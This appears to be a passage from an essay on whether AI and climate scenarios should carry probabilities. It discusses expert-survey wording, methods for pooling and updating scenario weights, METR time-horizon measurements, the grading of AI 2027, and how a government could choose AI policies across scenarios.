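### The dispute over emissions scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100, all of which assumed no new climate policies. The panel presented them as equally valid and gave none of them a probability. The next year it combined scenarios from this set with climate models and projected that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100.

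Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* in May 2001 that governments needed to know how likely the upper end of the warming range was, because 5.8 °C would be a far greater threat than 1.4 °C. If the experts would not tell them, he argued, policy analysts, who knew less, would have to guess.

Assuming that every temperature in the range is equally likely can be badly wrong. Suppose emissions can be 1, 1.5 or 2 units, each unit warms the planet by 1, 2 or 3 °C, and all nine combinations are equally likely. Warming then ranges from 1 to 6 °C. Someone who knew only that range and spread the probability evenly over it would estimate a 40% chance of more than 4 °C. The actual chance is 22%, because only two of the nine combinations exceed 4 °C. Extreme warming requires both high emissions and a sensitive climate, while several combinations lead to the middle of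 the range.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Nature* that July. They argued that natural scientists can estimate a probability by repeating an experiment, but nobody can repeat the twenty-first century. Emissions depend on population, technology and politics, which influence each other and depend on choices that people have not yet made. They feared that Schneider's approach would replace acknowledged uncertainty with expert opinion that had no real basis.

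Schneider answered in the journal *Climatic Change* the following year. He accepted that such probabilities would be subjective, but thought experts could state them openly, along with their reasons and how confident they were. He considered that better than leaving the estimates to people who had not studied the problem.

By then other scientists had already supplied probabilities. Also in July 2001, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a paper in *Science* that gave a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9 °C, calculated by treating the IPCC's emissions scenarios as equally likely. The IPCC had kept probabilities out of its own report, but they entered the debate anyway, based on equal weights that the scenario writers had never endorsed.

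Forecasters give useful probabilities for elections, although no election can be repeated. Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that the century cannot be repeated either, but that alone does not rule out assigning probabilities to its outcomes. The volunteers in the tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied gave useful probabilities for many one-off political events, but their questions stayed open for about three months on average, and skill over three months is weak evidence of skill over a hundred years. AI scenarios for 2030 fall between those two horizons, so a rough probability for a broad class of them is more defensible than one for emissions in 2100 was, but less defensible than one for next month's election.

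In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith, who both worked on energy and climate policy, went further than Schneider. They argued in *Climatic Change* that forecasters had consistently been overconfident in their long-range energy projections, and that detailed storylines without probabilities were likely to make the problem worse. Detail makes a story seem more probable and other routes to the same outcome harder to think of. People who have read four vivid scenarios may therefore underestimate how widely the future could vary. Morgan and Keith wanted analysts to start from a particular decision and estimate probabilities for the quantities that matter to it.

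For AI, an electricity company could ask how much power data centres will use in 2032. It would estimate a range and then look for ways the answer could fall outside it, such as a financial crash or much more efficient chips. The company might not need scenarios to do this.

People who write scenarios can reply that Morgan and Keith's method works only when the planner already knows which quantity matters. A defence ministry may not know whether to worry about stolen AI models, mass unemployment or an AI system that nobody controls. Scenarios help it find the right questions, and it can then estimate probabilities for the answers. On that view, the method follows scenario writing and does not replace it.

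### What the panel's 23% measured

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows how hard it is to collect probabilities for scenarios, even when researchers want them. Since June 2025, the institute has regularly asked specialists in computer science, economics, industry and policy for forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Narayanan co-authored, reported the first results from 339 experts in November 2025.

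One question described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030:

- *Slow.* AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- *Moderate.* AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- *Rapid.* AI matches or surpasses the best people at most work. It compresses years of research into months or days and writes prize-worthy novels.

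Murphy and colleagues asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match to the world. The average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. Murphy and colleagues reported the 23% and 28% as each scenario's chance of being the closest match, but readers soon pointed out that a forecast share of votes is not a probability. A pollster may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

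Three invented panellists show how much the difference can matter. All of them would answer 23%.

| Panellist | What the panellist expects | Expected share for "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" gets the most votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Moderate progress for certain, though 23% of the panel will call it rapid | 23% | 0% |
| Ben | A 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone chooses "rapid"; otherwise nobody does | 23% | 23% |
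| Chloe | A 40% chance that "rapid" wins with half the votes; otherwise it gets 5% | 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23% | 40% |

Ana is sure that progress will not be rapid and Chloe thinks rapid progress is quite likely, but the survey does not distinguish their views. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores this question by squared error, so Ben does best by answering with the average, 23%. If it scored the plain distance between forecast and result, he would do better to answer 0%, because he thinks the most likely result is that nobody will choose "rapid".

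Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one participant said afterwards that he had answered the wrong question. The answers behind the 23% are probably a mix of vote forecasts and the respondents' own probabilities, and nobody can now separate the two.

By early December the institute had corrected its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The researchers defended the question itself on the grounds that in 2030 they can count the panel's votes and score each forecast, whereas people may still be arguing about whether progress was "really" rapid. They also thought it useful to ask stubborn people what their colleagues would conclude. These are good reasons to ask about votes, but not to leave out the simpler question of how likely each expert thinks the rapid scenario is. One critic suggested asking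 both, so that readers would learn what the experts believe and researchers would still have forecasts they could score.

The words "best match" caused another problem by making the three options cover every future. Even a world in which AI stopped improving in 2025 has to match one of them best, presumably "slow", so the slow class contains much more than its description. Someone who thinks household robots will still be useless in 2030 would have to choose it, even though its description has robots handling dishwashers. Murphy and colleagues added to the confusion by summarising the slow scenario as a plateau with few improvements on current AI. A critic complained that the description was far too ambitious for the slowest option and could push people's estimates upwards. One of the researchers replied that some respondents thought AI had already reached that level. If respondents disagree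 that much about the present, they probably also draw the boundary between slow and moderate in different places.

### The economists' weights

The institute asked a better question in a later survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The survey used the same three scenarios but asked for the probability that each would get the most votes from a panel of experts in 2030. It collected answers between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, 69 economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and specialists from AI companies and policy institutes gave it 16.1%.

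These are real probabilities, but of a vote. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the panel will recognise it nine times out of ten, and if it does not, there is a 5% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" by mistake. The economist should answer

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%,

which is close to the survey's average. Karger and colleagues nevertheless describe the figures as the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress. The survey also showed respondents preliminary results from the panel's June 2025 question, in which the average expert expected 29.8% of the panel to choose slow, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid. That may have pulled their answers towards those figures.

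The economists disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. A quarter of them gave slow progress a probability below about 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. A planner who saw only the 38.6% average might think the economists had roughly agreed.

The survey is most useful for its *conditional forecasts*, which are estimates of what would happen if a given scenario occurred. The table shows the economists' median conditional forecasts for the United States, along with their unconditional forecasts, which allow for all three scenarios.

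| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Adults working or seeking work, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2030 | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 73.2% |
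| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |

The weights connect the first three columns to the last. For growth up to 2030,

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%,

which agrees with the unconditional forecast. The match need not be exact, because medians do not combine as neatly as averages do. Readers who disagree with the economists about AI can put in their own weights. Someone who gives 20% to slow progress, 30% to moderate and 50% to rapid would get growth of 2.8%.

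That is a small change for someone who has more than tripled the weight on rapid progress. The economists' conditional forecasts are close together, and they are very unsure what would happen within each scenario. Under rapid progress, for example, their median 10th and 90th percentiles for growth up to 2030 were 1.2% and 5.5%. Karger and colleagues measured this by splitting the variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread, into two parts:

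Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | scenario)] + Var(E[Y | scenario]).

The variance in economists' forecasts combines the average variance within a scenario with the variance between the scenarios' averages. For growth up to 2030, 95% of the variance was within scenarios and 5% was between them. Disagreement among economists about what AI would do to the economy in a given scenario accounted for 16% of the total, compared with 0.3% for disagreement about which scenario would occur. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

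The calculation has some weaknesses. Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios because they had asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast. This hides any difference between slow and moderate, but a rough calculation from the medians above suggests that separating them would raise the share between scenarios only to about 8%. They also discarded forecasts that contradicted each other. They report that this affected 11% to 21% of economists' answers, depending on the question, but their detailed results show about 6% to 16%. Economists may also have pictured different kinds of AI for the same scenario, in which case some of their apparent disagreement about the economy was about AI.

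Even so, the result limits how useful scenario probabilities are to a planner. These three scenarios describe AI's capabilities, so their weights are much less informative about growth than about capabilities. A finance ministry that mainly cares about growth could debate at length whether rapid progress deserves 14% or 30% and learn little. It would do better to base its scenarios on how fast businesses adopt AI, or to ask for growth forecasts directly, as Morgan and Keith would have advised.

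The conditional forecasts also depend on who answered. Karger and colleagues invited nearly 4,900 experts of all kinds, and few took part. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups. Under rapid progress, this lowered the median forecast for the share of adults working or seeking work in 2050 from 58% to 55%. That change is larger than the gap between the moderate and rapid scenarios in the table.

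The weights may also be going out of date faster than the conditional forecasts. Between 9 February and 2 March 2026, the institute gave its expert panel a shorter version of the survey. The 54 economists who answered gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, and slow progress 25%, compared with about 40%. The two surveys had different respondents, so events may not explain the whole change. But the forecasts of growth under rapid progress were similar, with a median of 3.0% up to 2030 compared with 3.3% in the main survey. A publisher who dates the weights and prints them separately from the conditional forecasts can replace the weights without rewriting the scenarios.

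## Correcting for overlap and updating weights as evidence arrives

A publisher who updates scenario weights has to know how much of the evidence is new. Forecasters read each other's work, so several scenarios may repeat the same story. Counting each repetition as separate evidence will move the weights too far.

### Near-copies

Suppose a planner collects four AI scenarios and gives each a quarter of the weight. Three retell *AI 2027* with a different name for the company, and the fourth describes the slow spread of AI that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The *AI 2027* story then has 75% of the weight only because it was popular enough for others to copy.

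Climate scientists have the same trouble with their models. Research centres borrow code from each other, so their models share errors. In 2017 Reto Knutti and colleagues published a formula that rewards a model for fitting the observations and penalises it for resembling other models:

wᵢ ∝ exp(−Dᵢ² / σ_D²) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−Sᵢⱼ² / σ_S²)), summing over every other model *j*.

Dᵢ is the distance between model *i* and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models *i* and *j*. The researcher chooses the constants σ_D and σ_S, which set how small each distance must be to count as close, and then scales the weights to add up to 100%. Knutti and colleagues applied this weighting to projections of Arctic sea ice and temperature, and argued that for many questions it makes no sense to treat all models equally.

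If the planner's four scenarios fit the data equally well, only the formula's denominator affects their weights. Each of the three copies is at distance zero from the other two, so it gets a weight of 1/(1 + 1 + 1), or one third. The fourth scenario is far from the other three and keeps a weight of 1. After the weights are scaled to sum to 100%, the three copies share 50% and the fourth scenario gets the other 50%.

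The formula measures only similarity, though, so it can't show whether one scenario copied another. "Slow Burn" and the "unused ability" future are only 4 apart on the UK government's six drivers. If σ_S is 6 and no other scenario is close to them, each would count as about 0.61 of a scenario, despite their opposite capability scores. When two teams reach the same future from separate evidence, a planner has more reason to expect it, yet the formula would mark both scenarios down. A better test is who wrote each scenario and from what data, which people who collect scenarios can usually find out. By that test, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* are one source on how fast AI will improve, and a wargame inspired by *AI 2027* adds very little.

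### The IPCC's scenario database

For its 2022 report on cutting emissions, the IPCC collected more than 3,000 scenarios. Of these, 1,202 passed its checks and had enough detail to estimate their warming. Modelling groups sent in whatever they had produced for their own projects. A few groups, including the teams behind the models REMIND and MESSAGE, supplied a large share of the scenarios, often by running one model many times with slightly different limits on total emissions.

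The IPCC warned readers that the collection of scenarios was not a statistical sample. But it also published medians, which give every scenario equal weight. The best known is 43%, the median cut in greenhouse-gas emissions between 2019 and 2030 across 97 scenarios that hold warming to about 1.5 °C. Governments included that number in their decision at the COP28 climate summit in 2023.

A prolific group can shift the median of a scenario set a long way. If one group submits five scenarios with a 50% cut, and two other groups submit one each, with cuts of 30% and 40%, the median scenario has a 50% cut, but the median across groups is 40%. To correct for this, Hamish Beath and colleagues proposed weighting each scenario by its quality, its relevance to the question and how much diversity it adds, in *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles of opportunity* (2025).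 Counting each group only once would be simpler, but it would discard most of the work of a group that had explored very different futures.

### Combining several people's weights

After removing duplicates, the planner still has to combine the weights of people who disagree. The simplest method, the *linear pool*, averages their probabilities. The *logarithmic pool* raises each person's probability to the power of that person's share of the vote, multiplies the results, and rescales them to add up to 100%. For a yes-or-no question and two people with equal shares, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of their odds.

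The two methods can produce very different results. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's debate on AI risk, the worried group put the probability of a catastrophe at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The linear pool of those two numbers is 10%, while the logarithmic pool is 1.7%.

The two groups also react differently to news. Suppose both see evidence they agree is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't.

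| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 10% | 1.7% |
| Each group updates, then the planner pools | 36% | 15% |
| The planner pools, then updates | 53% | 15% |

With the logarithmic pool, the order of pooling and updating makes no difference, which suits a publisher who expects to update often. But if one person gives a scenario 0%, its pooled probability is 0%, whatever everybody else thinks. The result also depends on how finely the scenarios divide the future. Suppose two experts both give slow progress 50%, but one gives moderate progress 40% and rapid progress 10%, while the other gives moderate 10% and rapid 40%. Their logarithmic pool gives slow progress 56%. If the publisher had merged moderate and rapid into one scenario beforehand, it would be 50%.

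There is some evidence for the logarithmic method on short-range questions. Ville Satopää and colleagues reported in 2014 that averaging log-odds and then moving the result further from 50% beat a plain average on questions from the geopolitical forecasting tournament. This adjustment helps when each forecaster has different evidence, but it makes the pooled forecast overconfident when they have all read the same report. Since the choice of method alone can change the pooled forecast from 1.7% to 10%, a publisher should print the individual forecasts alongside it.

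### Changing the weights

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change when evidence arrives. For two scenario classes A and B and an observation E, its odds form is

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)].

The last bracket is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the observation under A divided by its probability under B. For example, the economists' average weights are 39% for slow progress, 47% for moderate and 14% for rapid, and a hypothetical finding might have probabilities under those three classes in the ratio 1:2:6.

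| Class | Old weight | Relative chance of the finding | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 1 | 39 | 18% |
| Moderate | 47% | 2 | 94 | 43% |
| Rapid | 14% | 6 | 84 | 39% |

One finding has nearly tripled the weight on rapid progress and still left it behind moderate, because it started so far back.

Overlap can also distort this calculation by counting the same evidence twice. If a second organisation republishes the finding and the planner updates again, the probability of rapid progress jumps to 69% without any new evidence. Doubt about the source makes the update smaller. Suppose a sound study would have a 10%, 20% or 60% chance of reporting the finding, depending on the scenario, but there is an even chance that the study is so flawed that it would report it 30% of the time in any scenario. Averaging gives chances of 20%, 25% and 45%, and the probability of rapid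 progress rises only to 24%.

If a finding has chances of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.6% under three classes, the new weights are the same as if the chances were 10%, 20% and 60%, because the ratios are the same. But a finding that is very unlikely under every class suggests that the true future is missing from the set. Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the listed classes, which is another reason to include "none of these".

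### Scoring, and what a story has to state

A *scoring rule* grades a forecast against the outcome. A rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score, where lower is better, is proper. For example, someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.60 for reporting certainty. The *logarithmic score*, −ln p, where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper. The difference between two scenarios' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. So if each scenario includes probabilities for the same indicators, a publisher can add up the scores as results come in and use the totals to update the weights.

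A story that gives single figures cannot be graded this way. *AI 2027* had AI systems scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best actual score was 74.5%. How much this miss counts against the story depends on the intended margin of error around the 85%. Suppose a rival had predicted 75%, give or take 5 points (one standard deviation on a bell curve). If the margin in *AI 2027* were also 5 points, the result would favour the rival by 9 to 1; if it were 15 points, the ratio would be less than 4 to 1.

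Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, did give a range when she forecast in January what the time horizon at 50% success would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and she decided that her forecast was much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, because she gave a range, anyone can grade her forecast in January 2027 and can already judge how much the new evidence should surprise her.

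### The OECD's paths against METR's measurements

Comparisons of time horizons depend heavily on the success rate used. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it fits a curve relating an AI system's chance of success to the time a human expert needs for the task, then reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success in August 2025 but only 25 minutes at 80%. Comparing its 50% measurement with an 80% forecast would therefore overstate its horizon more than fivefold.

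Hobbs and colleagues plotted the OECD's four paths at 80% success. The table below reconstructs them from GPT-5's time horizon of 25 minutes, using each scenario's rule and a first doubling time of seven months. The comparison point is METR's measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, published on 8 May 2026 and reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

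| Path | Horizon in May 2026 | When it reaches 3 hours 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | At most 50 minutes | Never |
| Progress slows | 58 minutes | October 2027 |
| Progress continues | 61 minutes | April 2027 |
| Progress accelerates | 62 minutes | February 2027 |
| **METR's measurement** | **3 hours 6 minutes** | **May 2026** |

The measured horizon was three times as long as on the fastest path. It had doubled about every three months, a pace that the accelerating path would not reach until late 2028. The stalled path is wrong for software. The horizons on the other three paths were within four minutes of each other after nine months, so the measured level alone is little help in choosing between them, but the doubling rate favours the accelerating path.

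Measurement errors probably don't explain the gap. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it changed the doubling time by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that lengthening a task from 2 to 30 minutes hardly makes it harder for AI. A tenfold gain in that range therefore takes little improvement in ability, but most of the rise from 25 minutes to 3 hours lies above that range.

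METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal does not give the success rate, so the one-week figure cannot go into the table.

A much bigger doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google reported for AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* trajectory were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. On this evidence, the OECD's slower paths could still be about right for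 what AI can do in an ordinary office. Before collecting any data, a publisher therefore has to state whether a scenario predicts the horizon on METR's tasks or the horizon in workplace use.

### The panel and the Riemann hypothesis

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues asked their panel how likely AI was to solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. The median answer was 60%. A quarter of the experts said more than 81%, and another quarter said less than 30%.

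Little more than a year later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI reported this in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

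| Forecast for 2040 | Brier score | Implied chance by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.98 | 3% |
| 60% | 0.32 | 7% |
| 81% | 0.07 | 13% |

The last column assumes that the chance was the same in every year up to 2040, which probably few panellists believed exactly. On that assumption, the early proof favours someone who gave 81% over someone who gave 30% by more than 4 to 1. But the proof is only one event, and a reckless forecaster would have scored better on it than a careful one.

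Other forecasts were also too low. In late 2025 the panel's median forecast for the best score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that 33% meant 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three. In a survey in April and May 2026, experts expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Mythos Preview had nearly reached that level before the survey closed.

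Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, graded several groups of forecasters, and himself, against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Pooling forecasts can't correct an error that nearly all of them share, and their narrow spread makes the average look trustworthy.

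### *AI 2027* graded, then overtaken

Few scenario writers check their own work in public, but Lifland and Kokotajlo did so in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). In February, they estimated that progress on the quantities they could measure was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. In July, they added a note raising the estimate to about 75%.

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
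| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months between the top US companies |

Overlap affected even this grade, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where the scenario did well. Counting every prediction equally gave an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category first, which gave 58–66%. Their preference was reasonable because the seven forecasts about computing power don't count as separate tests of a theory about AI research.

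A pace of 65% is hard to convert into a weight, because the method assumes that the scenario is right apart from its speed and measures only how fast events are unfolding relative to it. Updating the weights would require knowing how likely the same results were if AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor might well have expected agents that earn a lot of money and make mistakes on errands.

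The *AI 2027* team has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) barely changed their dates but relied less on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon does.

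METR then studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put real progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even under their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They now all expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

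In one method, Lifland and colleagues apply Bayes' rule by simulating many futures with their model and keeping only those that match METR's estimate. The median arrival date in the remaining futures is February 2027. When they also require a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moves later, because that speed-up implies slower growth than in most of the futures that matched METR's estimate. Few futures meet both conditions, so the result depends heavily on the model's most extreme assumptions. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model went wrong somewhere but have not settled where.

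They also list simpler methods, most of which point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These look like several witnesses, but nearly all of them draw on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures. For *n* estimates whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent ones is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Six estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 6/(1 + 5 × 0.8) = 1.2.

The one shared source is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate and saw far more than any other outsider. But a planner who can't inspect the evidence should use a smaller likelihood ratio than one who can, as in the 24% example above.

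The finding also affects some premises more than others. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards thinking that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing power stops AI from helping much, but a shortage could still slow progress later. By Amdahl's law, a twofold speed-up means only that at most half of the work is stuck at the old speed, and nothing yet observed comes close to testing the 0.4% limit in Steve Newman's argument.

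### Whether to keep the losers

A year of rapid AI progress could be a reason to drop the slower scenarios. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in 2004 that about half of a sample of American newspaper articles on global warming gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, long after scientists had largely agreed on the human one. A scenario set that still gives a quarter of its pages to a plateau could mislead readers in the same way.

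The objection holds for some scenarios. If four independent findings each have the 1:2:6 ratio used above, slow progress falls from 39% to 0.2%, and giving it equal prominence would be false balance. A scenario in which AI never gets past four-hour software tasks is already wrong, and it should be withdrawn or rewritten so that the stall begins from the capabilities of late 2026.

But most of the recent evidence is about what AI can do, while several of the slower scenarios are about how AI affects society. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested how far evidence about AI's capabilities settles questions about its social effects. They asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters for the probability that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 had. They then asked what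 the probability would be if various test results had come in.

| | Specialists (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress triples in speed | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme effects on society | More than 18% | Less than 0.5% |

The month-long projects nearly eliminated the disagreement between superforecasters and specialists about speed. The implied likelihood ratio was about 2.5 for superforecasters and about 1 for specialists, presumably because the specialists already expected the result. AI outperforming people on day-long research tasks would have changed neither group's views much, since many participants already expected that by 2027.

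The extreme effects included a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year, and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. The groups' forecasts of these effects stayed far apart even when they were told to assume that progress had become ten times as fast. Specialists generally thought that a tripling of the pace implied AGI, and that AGI would transform energy use. Superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hinder such changes. Eighteen people are too few for precise figures, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, but the pattern agrees with the economists' survey, in which the choice of AI scenario accounted for little of the uncertainty about growth.

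Recent tests are also consistent with a slow spread of AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November results, which include tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of the tests useful. Kapoor told reporters he was not surprised. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of capability.

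None of this gives "normal technology" a permanent place in the set. If it is compatible with every new capability, capability data can never count against it, so its defenders need to name evidence that could. They might forecast, with ranges, what share of working hours AI will assist in 2028 or how fast output per worker will grow, and the *AI 2027* camp could do the same. Murphy and colleagues' panel has already made one such forecast, with a median of 18% of American working hours assisted by generative AI by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and a 25% chance that the share will be below 9%.

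## Choosing policies across a set of scenarios

A single hypothetical finding raised the weight on rapid AI progress from 14% to 39%. Many decisions stay the same over a wide range of weights, though, so governments don't have to rewrite their plans after every such change, which would make the weights nearly useless to them. A planner can calculate where each decision's range ends.

### Three policies and three scenario classes

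Suppose a government can launch an emergency programme now, prepare in stages, or wait. The emergency programme would include guarded data centres, compulsory safety tests and a fund for people who lose their jobs. Staged preparation would start with a team of evaluators and a few legal powers. The invented costs below are in billions of dollars and include harm from AI, the price of the policy and any growth lost to unnecessary rules. The figure in brackets is the *regret*, the extra cost compared with the best policy for that scenario class.

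| Policy | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress | Worst cost | Largest regret | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme | 110 (110) | 100 (80) | 150 (0) | 150 | 110 | 111 |
| Staged preparation | 30 (30) | 30 (10) | 220 (70) | 220 | 70 | 57 |
| Waiting | 0 (0) | 20 (0) | 500 (350) | 500 | 350 | 79 |

The last column uses the economists' average weights of 39% for slow progress, 47% for moderate and 14% for rapid. Staged preparation has the lowest expected cost, at 0.39 × 30 + 0.47 × 30 + 0.14 × 220 ≈ 57.

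A government that only wants to limit the worst cost would choose the emergency programme. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of economic models of climate change, warns that this rule is often too conservative.

In this table, the emergency programme costs 70 less than staged preparation if progress is rapid and at least 70 more otherwise. *Minimax regret*, a rule that picks the policy whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest, favours staged preparation.

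To find the probability at which the choice changes, compare two policies at a time. Let *e* be the extra cost of the more cautious policy if progress is not rapid, and *s* the amount it saves if progress is rapid. The cautious policy is worth its price when the probability of rapid progress exceeds

p\* = e / (e + s).

Staged preparation costs 30 more than waiting if progress is slow and 10 more if it is moderate, but 280 less if it is rapid. The probability of rapid progress above which staged preparation has a lower expected cost than waiting is therefore at most 30/310, or 9.7%. The emergency programme replaces staged preparation as the cheapest choice somewhere between 50% and 53%. Staged preparation is the best choice at any probability between 10% and 50%, however the remaining probability is divided between slow and moderate progress.

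An economist who gives rapid progress a 14% probability and a forecaster who gives it 39% can therefore support the same policy. This also partly eases the dispute over whether scenarios should carry probabilities, because an official may only need to know whether the probability is above or below a threshold.

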